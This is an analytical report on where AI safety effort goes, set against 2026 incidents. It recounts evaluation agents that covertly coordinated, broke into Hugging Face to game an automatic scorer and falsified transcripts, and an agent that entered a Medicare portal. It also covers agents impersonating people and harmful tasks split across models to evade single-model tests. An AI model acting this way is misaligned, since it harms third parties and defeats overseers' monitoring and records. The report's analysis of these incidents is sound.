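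A company with a blank entry may still have tested its agent, because the survey covers only public information and the developers of just four agents replied with substantive comments. Still, a customer or regulator can't rely on tests that nobody outside the company has seen. The more serious limitation for understanding 2026 is that Staufer and colleagues left out agents that companies use only internally.

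### Why testing one model at a time can miss group failures

Hammond and colleagues classify failures in groups of agents by the agents' goals. Agents with the same goal may fail to work together (miscoordination), and agents with different goals may end up in conflict. Agents may also collude, cooperating where people need them not to, as when pricing agents for rival shops settle on a high price.

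Most safety tests give one model a task and record what it does. That shows how the model behaves alone. Take an invented case in which each of 1,200 agents has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding some way to cheat. A tester who runs one agent 100 times will see no cheating about 90 percent of the time. If the 1,200 agents are truly isolated, about one of them will cheat on average. If they can exchange messages, one discovery is enough for all of them. The chance of at least one discovery is

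1 − 0.999^1200 ≈ 0.70

so the expected number of cheating agents rises from 1.2 to about 840. No agent has become any more inclined to cheat than it was in the test.

Groups of models can also do things that none of their members would do knowingly. A cyberattack can be split into steps that each look harmless, and different models can carry out different steps. Each model might still pass a safety test that asks it to carry out the whole attack, by refusing.

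Shared flaws are another problem, since almost all the agents in the Index run on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families of models. If 1,000 agents each have an independent 1 percent chance of failing on a given day, about ten fail every day, and people can learn to deal with that. If they all have the same flaw and something triggers it on 1 percent of days, the average is still ten a day, but all 1,000 fail on the same days. A test of one agent can't distinguish these cases, because the agent fails 1 percent of the time in both.

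Testing agents in groups is the obvious remedy, but it is difficult. Thirty products make 435 possible pairs, and larger groups and different settings add more cases to test. Hammond and colleagues note that rival developers might have to test their agents together, which they may resist for commercial reasons. Researchers are also still working out how group failures would happen, so it is unclear what testers should look for, and a poor test could give false reassurance.

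### The Hugging Face break-in

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best-documented group failure so far. OpenAI had started a cybersecurity evaluation with tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work in isolation. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had received impossible tasks because of a mistake in the benchmark. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could pass anyway.

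The group reached milestones that METR thinks no agent could have reached alone. Some agents ran experiments that put their own task at risk because the results would help the others. Hammond and colleagues had warned about something close to this, and testing the same models one at a time would probably not have revealed it.

When Hugging Face disclosed the attack, neither it nor OpenAI knew that OpenAI's agents were responsible. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, the attack peaked between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected its own data. One of OpenAI's internal monitoring tools raised an alert on 19 July, and on 20 July the company found evidence that its own agents were the attackers.

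OpenAI did have extensive records, but METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated. An activity record is much less useful if the agent can change it, so developers need to keep records where agents can't alter them. There were also too many records for people to read. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that METR describes as often unreliable.

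Nobody had agreed in advance how to investigate such an incident. OpenAI decided which dates and questions METR could examine, and excluded earlier incidents that happened during training. It could also remove non-public information from the report, although METR says OpenAI made no important cuts beyond those the report mentions. The Decoder reported that METR has since urged companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers examine the most serious ones. It would have been better to settle these terms before the first big incident, when no company had an embarrassing case to defend.

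The break-in is an imperfect test of the complaint about neglected trends, because it happened inside one company and had little to do with the number of agents in public use. Better identification of consumer products would not have prevented it. The growth in compute is more relevant, because a developer now has enough to launch tens of thousands of agents in a single experiment. OpenAI was buying the chips, so it could foresee this better than anyone.

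Other incidents in 2026 involved agents posing as people. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) recounts how OpenAI agents turned an old German-language wiki into a message board and, in May, made some edits under a name that looked almost identical to an administrator's. OpenAI seems to have known about this for months before it became public. In the UK AI Security Institute's test, an agent used several fake identities to persuade a real software maintainer to approve malicious code. Labels for agents do little in such cases, because a website can't assume that a visitor without a label is human. It would have to ask human visitors for proof as well, and they would lose some of their privacy.

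### Three readings of the same incidents

Many alignment researchers saw the incidents as evidence that developers can't yet give agents the right goals. They expect the problem to get harder as agents learn to hide their reasoning. Security practitioners mostly saw companies that had neglected basic precautions. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes both reactions and takes a position between them.

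They agree with the practitioners that OpenAI's protections were inadequate, and think that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. But they don't think existing methods will be enough for more capable agents. They want more investment in AI control, which means containing and monitoring agents so that they can't do much damage even if their aims are bad. The money should go to research, to turning known techniques into usable tools, and to changes within companies so that people use them. They also want policymakers to make clear that companies are liable for what their agents do. They think an extra dollar spent on control will probably achieve more than one spent on alignment.

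The evidence supports reading the attack as both an alignment failure, which explains why the agents tried to break in, and a security failure, which explains why they succeeded. METR found that some agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned task and joined it anyway, so this was more than a misunderstanding of instructions. OpenAI's monitoring also failed to alert the researchers running the evaluation, which is a security failure whatever the agents intended.

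The disagreement matters more for what happens next. Kapoor and Narayanan are somewhat reassured that these agents came to public attention while they were still bad at covering their tracks. If later agents are much better at it, monitoring will catch less and the case for alignment research will be stronger. How soon that happens is a crux. But better monitoring is worth having under any of the three readings, so a company doesn't need to settle the crux before paying for it.

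Kapoor and Narayanan also admit that their essay *AI as Normal Technology* concentrated on AI in widespread use and paid too little attention to risks that arise while companies are developing and evaluating models. They say they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and that they underestimated how quickly AI could improve at cyberattacks. This complicates the complaint about cruxes, because two of the best-known critics of speculative risk overlooked the stage at which the year's most prominent incident began. Alignment researchers, who spend far more time on uncertain questions, had long worried about agents escaping their developers' control.

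### How much was foreseeable?

Hammond and colleagues published their warning in February 2025, 17 months before the break-in. They wrote that developers were testing AI systems in isolation although the systems would soon interact, and that researchers had "systematically underappreciated and understudied" the resulting risks. The idea was much older. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety* traces the research behind its funding call to work by Marvin Minsky in 1986.

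That call opened on 11 June 2026 and offered up to $10 million for research. Grants could be as large as $1 million, so the fund could support as few as ten large projects. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026), which announced the call, repeated that most safety evaluations look at models in isolation, so not much had changed in 16 months. Applications were due by 8 August, almost four weeks after the Hugging Face attack ended. The funders planned to announce awards in the autumn, so none of the money could have paid for research before the attack.

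The call's late date is evidence that funders were slow to expand the field, but some work was already being funded. Hammond and colleagues list several earlier sources of funding, including programmes from 2023 and 2024. An earlier call might not have helped much, because the Cooperative AI Foundation and its partners wanted research on agents that different organisations deploy and that interact on shared infrastructure. The agents that attacked Hugging Face all belonged to one company, which had not intended them to interact.

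The warning was less clear than it now seems. Hammond and colleagues describe more than thirty ways groups of agents could cause trouble, from price-fixing to military escalation. "Swarm attacks" stand out on that list in retrospect, but a reader in 2025 had no obvious reason to pick them over the others. Even Ajeya Cotra, the METR forecaster who helped investigate, was surprised by what she found. According to Techdirt, she had expected a few escaped agents that left one another occasional notes and were trying to steal the answers.

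OpenAI has said that "with the benefit of hindsight" it could have acted sooner on some early signals. That may be right, but in an experiment with tens of thousands of agents, those signals would have been mixed with many false alarms, much like those in the crisis detector example. A fair judgment depends on what was worth doing given the evidence available in early 2025. Good monitoring of large experiments was clearly worth doing, as were keeping tamper-resistant records and giving outsiders a reliable way to reach someone at the company. All three take fairly few resources and would help with many kinds of incident. A research programme on isolated test agents that secretly organise would have been much harder to justify, because it required guessing the particular failure.

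### Australia's 84 days

In June 2026 an OpenAI model researching Australian healthcare costs got into parts of a government statistics service for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) reports that the model reached aggregate statistics and internal file names, and that neither OpenAI nor the government had found evidence of access to patient records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that the model had also written files to an internal server, which investigators were still examining in late September. The direct damage seems to have been small, so the incident is more interesting as a test of how quickly a victim finds out.

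Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) assembles the dates from press reports and OpenAI's own account.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 June | The model gains access |
| Mid-August | OpenAI discovers this while reviewing older activity after the Hugging Face break-in |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency responsible |
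| 11 September | Someone at the agency reads the email |
| 15 September | The agency informs Australia's cyber intelligence service |
| 22 September | The agency first asks OpenAI for details |
| 24 September | Albanese makes the breach public |

Albanese said that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). OpenAI said it had wanted to complete its investigation before giving agencies a detailed account, but accepted that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. Incident reporting also depends on the recipient handling reports competently, and the government was slow too. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that show delays in Canberra, and the agency took 12 days after the email arrived to ask OpenAI a question.

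Two American states have set deadlines for reports of this kind, as The Paypers reported in November 2026. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to report within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

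Suppose Australia had had such a rule, it covered this breach, and the clock started when OpenAI discovered the access, around 15 August. A 15-day limit would have brought the notice forward from 10 September to about 30 August, saving 11 of the 84 days. A 72-hour limit would have brought it forward to about 18 August, saving 23. But roughly 58 of the 84 days passed before OpenAI noticed anything, and a reporting deadline would not have shortened that period. Faster detection would have helped more than even the strictest deadline. OpenAI might have taken longer still to notice if the Hugging Face break-in had not prompted it to look.

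The American laws may not have applied, because they cover only critical incidents, and a model reading aggregate statistics and file names may well not count as one. A report to California would also have been little use to Services Australia unless someone in California had passed it on. Agents act across borders whenever they open a foreign website, so a reporting system that protects their victims has to require that victims be notified, wherever they are.

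## Where does AI safety effort go?

The incidents of 2026 exposed some missing preparation, but judging whether it was missing across the whole field requires counts of what people write, fund and work on. Several such counts exist, but their compilers defined "AI safety" differently, and none was designed to compare work on cruxes with preparation for trends. The counts show fairly clearly what the field publishes, but are much less informative about what it leaves undone.

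### Research papers

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 9,439 papers from January 2020 to March 2025 on generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. The study classified 1,178 of the papers as research on safety and reliability.

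Their headline figure is that only 4 percent of company papers and 6 percent of university papers dealt with high-stakes topics such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. These are shares of all the generative AI papers, most of which have nothing to do with safety.

Strauss and colleagues first searched for words such as "safety", "bias" and "evaluation", which removed about half of the papers, and then used a language model to filter out about two thirds of the rest. They also used a model to put each remaining paper into exactly one of eight categories, such as alignment or interpretability, based on its title and abstract. To avoid counting joint papers twice, they divided the credit among institutions, so a paper with four authors, two of them at OpenAI, counts as half an OpenAI paper.

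A separate search of titles and abstracts produced the high-stakes figure. With credit divided in this way, the search found 67 of 1,527 company papers and 217 of 3,578 university papers. The appendix lists fewer papers overall for both groups, which would raise the shares to about 5 and 7 percent.

A keyword search like this can miss many relevant papers. The search terms for medicine were "hospital", "health insurance" and "clinician", so a paper about diagnosing patients would count only if its abstract used one of them. The terms for behavioural risks included "addictive" and "persuasion", but nothing about companionship or emotional reliance. The search could also count too many papers. Any paper with "financial" in its abstract counted as a finance paper, and only 18 percent of the finance papers were safety research.

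Strauss and colleagues give that percentage for each topic, which implies that roughly 115 of the matching papers were safety research. There were 693 safety papers after dividing the credit, so about one in six dealt with a high-stakes topic. This figure is rough, but it is a better measure of how safety researchers spend their time than the 4 percent figure, and it is much less alarming.

Neither number is a good measure of preparation for agents. The search terms included "audits" but none for agent identification, activity records or incident reports. Strauss and colleagues call company research on agentic safety, one of the eight categories, "notably absent". But each paper could have only one category, so a paper that tested an agent could easily have ended up under testing and evaluation. The data also stop early, which matters because safety research has grown quickly. By one keyword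 count, researchers posted 3,813 safety papers in 2025, almost as many as in the previous four years together. Companies can also monitor their agents without writing papers about it, and that work would not be counted.

Estimates of AI safety effort depend at least as much on where the field's boundary is drawn as on the search terms. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences and kept 6,442 on AI safety or AI ethics. Of these, 2,874 matched only safety terms, 2,959 matched only ethics terms and 609 matched both. Ethics here covers fairness, transparency and accountability, including who is responsible when an AI system does harm. Counting only the papers that matched safety terms alone leaves out more than half of this literature, including some that looks a lot like preparation.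 Researchers in each camp may not notice the omission, because 83 percent of co-authorship links were within the same camp.

### What technical researchers produced in 2025

A yearly "shallow review" of technical AI safety is more detailed. It lists papers and posts from December 2024 to November 2025 under research agendas (groups of projects with similar aims or methods). The agendas contain 772 entries, not counting the separate lists for each company.

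| Branch of the review | Entries | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Training, monitoring and controlling models from the outside | 222 | 29% |
| Interpretability | 202 | 26% |
| Evaluations | 183 | 24% |
| Theory | 65 | 8% |
| "Multi-agent first" | 62 | 8% |
| Using AI to make AI safe | 25 | 3% |
| Systems designed to be safe from the start | 13 | 2% |

Interpretability research tries to work out how a model produces its answers by examining what happens inside it. It has more than eight times as many entries as research on aligning several AI systems with one another, which has 24. The other 38 entries under "multi-agent first" mostly concern whose values an AI should follow and how to align groups or institutions that include people, so counting all 62 as preparation for a world with many AI agents would overstate the amount of such work.

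The comparison is less damning than it looks because the review excludes much of the relevant work. Its *Methodology* page lists misuse, policy, resilience, standards and automated cybersecurity among the exclusions. These rule out much of the preparation for agents, since incident reporting and liability rules are policy, and fixing software flaws faster is cybersecurity. The review also excludes strategy, where most arguments about timelines and takeoff would appear, so it covers neither side of the complaint well.

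The compilers collected more than 3,000 candidate links, filtered them with a language model and checked the remaining links by hand. A work can appear under several agendas, so the 772 entries cover fewer distinct works. They say they mostly capture "legible work on legible problems", meaning problems that people can write papers about. An engineer who builds activity logs that agents can't alter does useful work but probably wouldn't appear in the review.

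### Grants

Another dataset, compiled in mid-2026, records 323 events in AI safety since 2005, including new organisations, publications and grants. Its itemised grants add up to $763.6 million. Evaluations received about $96.7 million of this, nearly all in 2024 and 2025. Interpretability received $1.04 million.

The grant figure for interpretability must be far below the full cost of the research. A keyword search found about 1,220 interpretability papers from 2020 through 2025, including 657 in 2025. If grants had funded all of them, each paper would have cost about $850. Interpretability had 37 times as many papers per grant dollar as the field's average, while evaluations were close to the average. AI companies, universities and investors must be paying for most interpretability research. Goodfire, an interpretability startup, raised $50 million from investors, which the dataset records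 separately from grants.

The evaluations figure depends heavily on how the compiler classified government money. About $66 million of it is funding for Canada's and Australia's AI safety institutes and the EU's AI Office. The compiler put a £100 million British programme (about $125 million) under field-building, although the institute that grew out of it is known largely for evaluations. If that programme were counted as evaluations instead, evaluations would have about $222 million and field-building would fall from $326 million to $201 million.

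The investments may be more relevant to preparation than the grants. Investors put $268.5 million into five safety startups, and all but Goodfire's $50 million went to companies that sell security for AI systems. Customers buy that security to protect systems they already use, so they are paying for some preparation that charities and governments might otherwise have to fund.

The dataset also suggests that strategic work increased, but more slowly than other work. "Foundations and strategy", a group that includes forecasting, accounted for 67 percent of recorded events from 2005 to 2013 but only 6 percent from 2024 to mid-2026. The early share represents six of nine events. The later share represents about five of 82 events other than grants, in a period less than a third as long.

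The compiler warns against reading much into such counts, because recent years were searched far more thoroughly than earlier ones. The grant total mixes money already paid with budgets that governments have only announced. It contains no payments from 2026, so it leaves out the $10 million call for multi-agent research that opened that June.

### People

About 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety and 500 on policy, governance and advocacy, according to an estimate from September 2025. The total was about 1,100, up from about 400 in 2022.

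The estimate covers organisations known for safety work, so it misses people who do similar work elsewhere. It credits Anthropic with 40 technical safety staff, Google DeepMind with 30 and OpenAI with 15. The shallow review gives a guess of more than 500 people at AI companies who work on improving models' behaviour after their initial training, although many of them might not call their work safety. The estimate also contains errors that make the total too low in some places and too high in others. It gives CHAI 10 technical staff, though a member of CHAI put the number at 18, and it lists Apart Research, a safety nonprofit, twice, once with 10 people and once with 40.

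Staff numbers suggest very different priorities from grants. In the estimate, organisations labelled as interpretability groups had about 120 people, and those labelled as evaluation groups had 100. Measured by grants alone, evaluations looked more than ninety times as large as interpretability.

Very few people forecast AI for a living. Epoch AI, the AI Futures Project and AI Impacts, which surveys AI experts, had at most 33 staff between them, or 3 percent of the total. This overstates the work on timelines, because Epoch AI spends much of its effort measuring trends. Groups labelled "multi-agent alignment" had 11 people. Moving every full-time forecaster to another topic would hardly change the field as a whole, though adding 33 people to the multi-agent groups would quadruple their staff. Many other researchers argue about timelines without being paid to, and there is no count of the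 hours they spend on it.

### What specialists say should come next

A small budget doesn't prove that a problem is neglected, because some problems need little money and others wouldn't benefit from more. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) tried to find out where more money would help. They invited 515 researchers to rate 105 areas of technical research, and 53 took part.

For each area they knew well, respondents rated two statements from 1 to 5. The first was that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing severe harm, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage. The second was that spending $10 million over two years would bring measurable progress. An area's "promise" score is the product of its two average ratings, with a maximum of 25.

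| Rank | Research area | Promise | Ratings per statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Predicting new abilities as models grow | 21.25 | 3–4 |
| 3 | Testing for deception, scheming and persuasion | 20.19 | 4 |
| 4 | Monitoring agents | 19.70 | 9 |
| 7 | Multi-agent evaluations | 18.35 | 7 |
| 8 | Multi-agent security | 18.29 | 6–7 |
| 13 | Checking and applying interpretability methods | 17.50 | 7–8 |
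| 60 | Feature and circuit analysis | 10.86 | 6–7 |

These specialists ranked two areas that bear on cruxes slightly above monitoring agents, which is a form of preparation. Predicting new abilities bears directly on timelines, and tests for deception bear on whether deceptive AI is likely. But the top score rests on only three importance ratings, all 5s. If one of those three people had answered 3, the area would have dropped to sixth. The ranking for monitoring agents is better supported, with nine ratings and some of the strongest agreement in the survey.

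Priorities and output differ most clearly on feature and circuit analysis, which means finding the parts of a model that represent particular ideas or carry out particular computations. It ranked 60th of the 76 areas with enough survey responses, while every area in the survey's "multi-agent interactions" category made the top 30. Yet the two agendas in the shallow review that most closely match feature and circuit analysis have 77 entries, against 24 for aligning multiple AIs. Delay may explain some of this mismatch, since the survey closed in March 2025 and researchers need time to change direction. Respondents also disagreed sharply about circuit analysis, and they rated the practical use of interpretability highly. Still, the mismatch is some evidence that multi-agent research was getting too little effort.

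O'Brien and colleagues left out policy and dropped 29 areas that attracted too few ratings, including auditing and identifying which model produced a piece of text. They also had to drop evaluations of AI's ability to automate AI research, which is central to the debate about timelines. The survey therefore omits some of the most obvious candidates for preparation and one of the most discussed cruxes.

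*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a more recent exercise, supports preparation more directly. It consulted more than 20 leaders and specialists from industry, government and civil society. Sharing information about incidents ranked second for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness, and rules for what agents may do ranked third for importance. Incident response plans ranked third for cost-effectiveness, with a risk management framework for agents just behind.

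The list contains only security projects, so it can't show that incident sharing deserves money more than alignment research does. Some of the people who ran the exercise have a financial interest in the results. Gekker and colleagues disclose that three of them work for Irregular, which sells security testing and audits to AI companies, and that another co-founded a startup that makes tools for monitoring agents. RAND, the research institute involved, asked independent reviewers to check for bias. Incident sharing is less obviously profitable for either company than audits or monitoring, so its high rank is somewhat easier to trust.

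The largest expert ranking is about danger. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, questioned 272 experts in three rounds, and participants could read one another's reasons and revise their answers. The experts rated the severity of 24 risks over five years on a scale from 1 to 5. The five highest averages were:

- dangerous capabilities, 3.49
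- competition between developers or states, 3.49
- weapons and cyberattacks, 3.49
- concentration of power, 3.47
- false information, 3.44

The averages are so close that the order of the five means very little. Multi-agent risks, which MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* defines as including conflict, collusion and cascading failures, were among the 24 but not in the top five. Overreliance on AI, the risk most closely tied to growth in the number of users, ranked 20th for severity, but eighth when all the experts chose the three risks that concerned them most.

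Dividing money in proportion to these ratings would be a mistake because, as Saeri and colleagues point out, they did not ask which risks are easiest to reduce. Suppose one risk has a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and another has a 10 percent chance. If $10 million could lower the first chance to 19 percent or the second to 8 percent, it would be better spent on the smaller risk. Spending is also hard to match to risks, since interpretability might help with several of the 24, and very little technical research addresses the concentration of power.

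### Sorting effort into cruxes and preparation

One way to sort projects is to ask whether they would still be worth funding if growth in compute, users and agents stopped, and whether they would be if someone settled the cruxes. A timeline forecast has no use once everyone knows the date. Incident reporting would still be useful after the cruxes were settled, but less so if the number of agents stopped growing. Crux work also includes projects that bet on a particular answer. For instance, research on systems with provable safety makes most sense if alignment is very hard.

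Applied to the 772 entries in the shallow review, these questions give something like this:

| Type of work | What it includes | Entries | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly crux work | Tests for deception and self-replication, measures of progress towards AGI, theory, systems designed to be safe | 131 | 17% |
| Mainly preparation | Aligning multiple AIs, safeguards on models in use, protecting open models and training data | 38 | 5% |
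| Both | AI control, monitoring models' reasoning, other evaluations | 169 | 22% |
| No clear type | Interpretability, most training methods and the rest | 434 | 56% |

Sorted this way, there is more than three times as much crux work as preparation. But if everything in the "both" row counted as preparation, preparation would have 207 entries and overtake crux work. Moving theory to the last row, because mathematicians may study agency without betting on anything, would halve the crux total to 66. The counts can therefore support or undercut the complaint, depending on how the entries are sorted.

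Evaluations show why the types are hard to separate. Suppose a tester finds that a new model can break into a well-defended company network. A strategist can use the result as evidence on whether AI helps attackers more than defenders, which is a crux. The developer can use it to decide which safeguards to add before release. A software company can use it as a warning that freely downloadable models may have the same skill within months. All three use the same test, so a reader couldn't tell from the paper's title or abstract whether the test was crux work or preparation. Even tests for deception are partly preparation, because developers will need to repeat them on every new model.

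Monitoring is mixed in a different way. In the crude model from earlier, N agents that each cause serious harm at a rate of r per year produce N × r harms. If a monitor stops a fraction c of these, it prevents

c × N × r

harms a year. The trend determines N, and the crux of deceptive AI affects c, because agents that hide their intentions are harder to catch. Take 10 million agents and one serious harm per 100,000 agents a year, which makes 100 harms. A monitor that stops 80 percent of them prevents 80. If agents learned to evade it and c fell to 20 percent, it would prevent only 20. But if the number of agents also grew tenfold, it would prevent 200, more than it did before they learned to evade it. The same monitoring project can therefore lose effectiveness because of how a crux turns out and gain value because a trend continues.

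Much of interpretability fits neither type for now. A reliable method for reading a model's intentions would help settle the crux about deception, and a version that is cheap to run might monitor millions of agents, but most of the 202 entries are not ready for either use.

The grants are even harder to sort. Field-building, evaluations and grants without a specific topic make up two thirds of the money, and each could fund either type of work. About 220 of the 500 non-technical staff are at organisations labelled "governance", a label that covers officials who enforce the EU's AI law as well as researchers who write about the long-term future. Dividing the staff and grants properly would require knowing what each person works on and what each grant funds, which the datasets mostly don't record.

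## Does attention to cruxes crowd out preparation?

Preparation is scarce by several of these counts, but we can't tell why from the counts. Crux work crowds out preparation only if both draw on the same limited resource and some of what crux work uses would otherwise have gone to preparation.

Suppose C people work on cruxes and P people work on preparation, and that P₀ people would have worked on preparation if nobody had worked on cruxes. The number of people displaced from preparation by each person who works on cruxes is then

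d = (P₀ − P) / C

In the earlier example, a hundred people study timelines and five study incident reporting. If five people would have studied incident reporting anyway, d is 0. If 25 would have, d is 0.2, meaning the field has one fewer person working on preparation for every five timelines researchers. If alarming forecasts persuaded two of the five to take up incident reporting, P₀ is 3 and d is negative, at −0.02. A headcount gives C and P but not P₀, so people can agree on the headcount and still disagree about crowding out.

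### An experiment on the public

The closest thing to a direct test concerns a related claim, that talk of extinction distracts people from the harms AI already causes. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, others read about immediate problems such as bias and misinformation, others read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. All participants then rated AI's dangers.

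The catastrophic headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, but did not consistently reduce their concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read these headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This suggested distraction, but the difference was not quite statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. In the larger third experiment, the difference was 0.11 points in the opposite direction, which could easily be chance.

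However, a participant can rate both dangers ten out of ten, while a funder who spends a dollar on one can't spend it on the other. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The experiments also compared future harms with present ones, whereas much preparation is for harms that haven't happened yet.

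*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) concludes that the distraction argument is largely unsupported, because attention to immediate concerns held steady or grew alongside discussion of existential risk. That is some evidence against crowding out, but attention to immediate concerns might have grown faster without that discussion.

### Where the two could compete

Full-time forecasters can't have displaced much other work, because they make up at most 3 percent of the field. Informal argument about timelines could take up about as much time. If all of the field's roughly 1,100 people spent one hour of a 40-hour week on it, that would equal 27 or 28 full-time jobs, although people would spend some of those hours in the evening, outside work. Strategy's share of the field's work also fell as the field grew, whereas we would expect it to rise if strategists were displacing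 everyone else.

The field nearly tripled in three years, so newcomers could have expanded preparation without anyone having to stop working on cruxes. O'Brien and colleagues worry that new entrants, lacking better guidance, will follow the most visible labs and the prevailing paradigms, "potentially crowding out" less publicised work. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) observes that people often define the field as exclusively or mainly about catastrophic harm from future systems. A student who learns that definition may well conclude that tracing a minor breach of a Medicare portal falls outside AI safety.

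But the prevailing paradigm isn't mainly crux work. The shallow review had 202 entries on interpretability and 131 on everything that was mainly about cruxes, so a newcomer who didn't go into preparation was more likely to have chosen interpretability than crux work. Published agendas have also started to include preparation. In April 2025, *AI Agent Governance*, a guide from the policy think tank IAPS, reported that only a few researchers were working on the subject. A year later, Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* had sections on incident response and on institutions for AI agents, and its companion report made traceable identity one of ten principles for managing agents. Including a topic in an agenda doesn't mean that anyone is working on it, but newcomers can at least find it there.

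It is harder to judge whether attention to cruxes takes money away from preparation. Within a fixed budget, every grant displaces another, but the total has not been fixed. The itemised grants in the dataset described earlier rose from about $242 million in 2022 and 2023 to about $335 million between 2024 and mid-2026, a slightly longer period. Outside the safety field, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years in 2021. In August 2023, a few months after newspapers had widely reported warnings of extinction, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. The warnings therefore did not deter one important donor. This is weak evidence about competition inside the foundations that pay for alignment research, where the scarcest resource may be grantmakers' time to assess an unfamiliar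 subject.

Legislators' time is limited, and there is some evidence on each side. At Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, three of the four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk. But the executive order that President Biden signed the same week also covered fraud, bias, privacy and job losses. The better evidence against crowding out comes from California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which address severe risks from the most powerful models and require developers to report incidents. People worried about an uncertain catastrophe thus helped to produce incident reporting requirements, one of the main examples of preparation.

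Preparation can also suffer without any competition for resources, if people put it off until a question is settled. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord recalls that before ChatGPT, people with long timelines thought it "premature to do any work" on controlling advanced AI. Such waiting surely delayed some projects, but it is a poor explanation for the recent shortage. The average forecast for advanced AI on Metaculus, a prediction site, dropped from about 50 years away to about five within five years, and preparation should then have surged. Funding for evaluations did surge, but at the end of 2025 only one of 30 prominent agents signed its requests to websites. Perhaps some people were waiting for certainty rather than a shorter forecast. It seems likelier that the companies building the agents never consulted a forecast when deciding whether to sign requests.

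### Assumptions inside technical work

This evidence counts against the simple complaint that people study cruxes instead of preparing. A subtler version is more plausible, because researchers can't design an experiment without assuming something about where the danger lies, and those assumptions are often answers to cruxes. A researcher who spends no time debating deception may still have assumed an answer.

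*Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025), the review counted in the previous section, gives an unusually frank example in its case for steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by adjusting its internal signals while it runs. That case is largely a list of assumptions, including "assume no mesaoptimisers" (models that have acquired goals of their own in training) and the assumption that models can't easily deceive without practice. Someone who rejects those assumptions will probably choose a different project. The review also sorts agendas by the problem each addresses, with 24 on the difficulty of specifying human values and six on the tendency of a goal-directed system to resist shutdown or correction.

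The same thing happens on a larger scale in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's research plan. It names four areas of risk: misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, which arise from the interactions of many people, organisations or AI systems. The plan then concentrates on misuse and misalignment. A laboratory that expects danger to come from one badly aligned model will naturally test one model at a time. It may never run the experiment that would reveal 1,200 agents sharing their discoveries, even though nobody there decided against running it.

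A belief about the threat can also lead to preparation. DeepMind's plan includes monitoring and access control as a second line of defence, in case training fails to produce an aligned model. Concern about catastrophe helped create the American reporting laws, but it may also explain why they cover only critical incidents, which might well exclude a breach like Australia's. The problem in these cases is a threat model that is too narrow. Spending less time on cruxes would not correct it and might make it worse, since researchers who never discuss their assumptions about the threat are less likely to notice them.

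### Other reasons for the shortage

Company incentives explain a good deal about which safety research companies do. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) sorted 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, and found 31 on making better use of human feedback, 19 on interpretability and none on multi-agent safety. Feedback training makes a product more helpful, so it pays for itself. When agents from several companies cause harm together, the public and regulators may not know whom to blame, so no single company has much reason to prevent it.

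The same 80 papers provide a rough test of crowding out. Topics closely related to cruxes were also scarce, with only six papers: three on power-seeking, two on systems designed to be safe from the start, and one on "model organisms", simple models that researchers deliberately make deceptive to study them. So few papers can hardly have crowded out work on multi-agent safety. The count is old, and companies have since published much more on deception. It also missed some of DeepMind's research on groups of agents, as Delaney and colleagues acknowledge, partly because they relied on searching titles for keywords.

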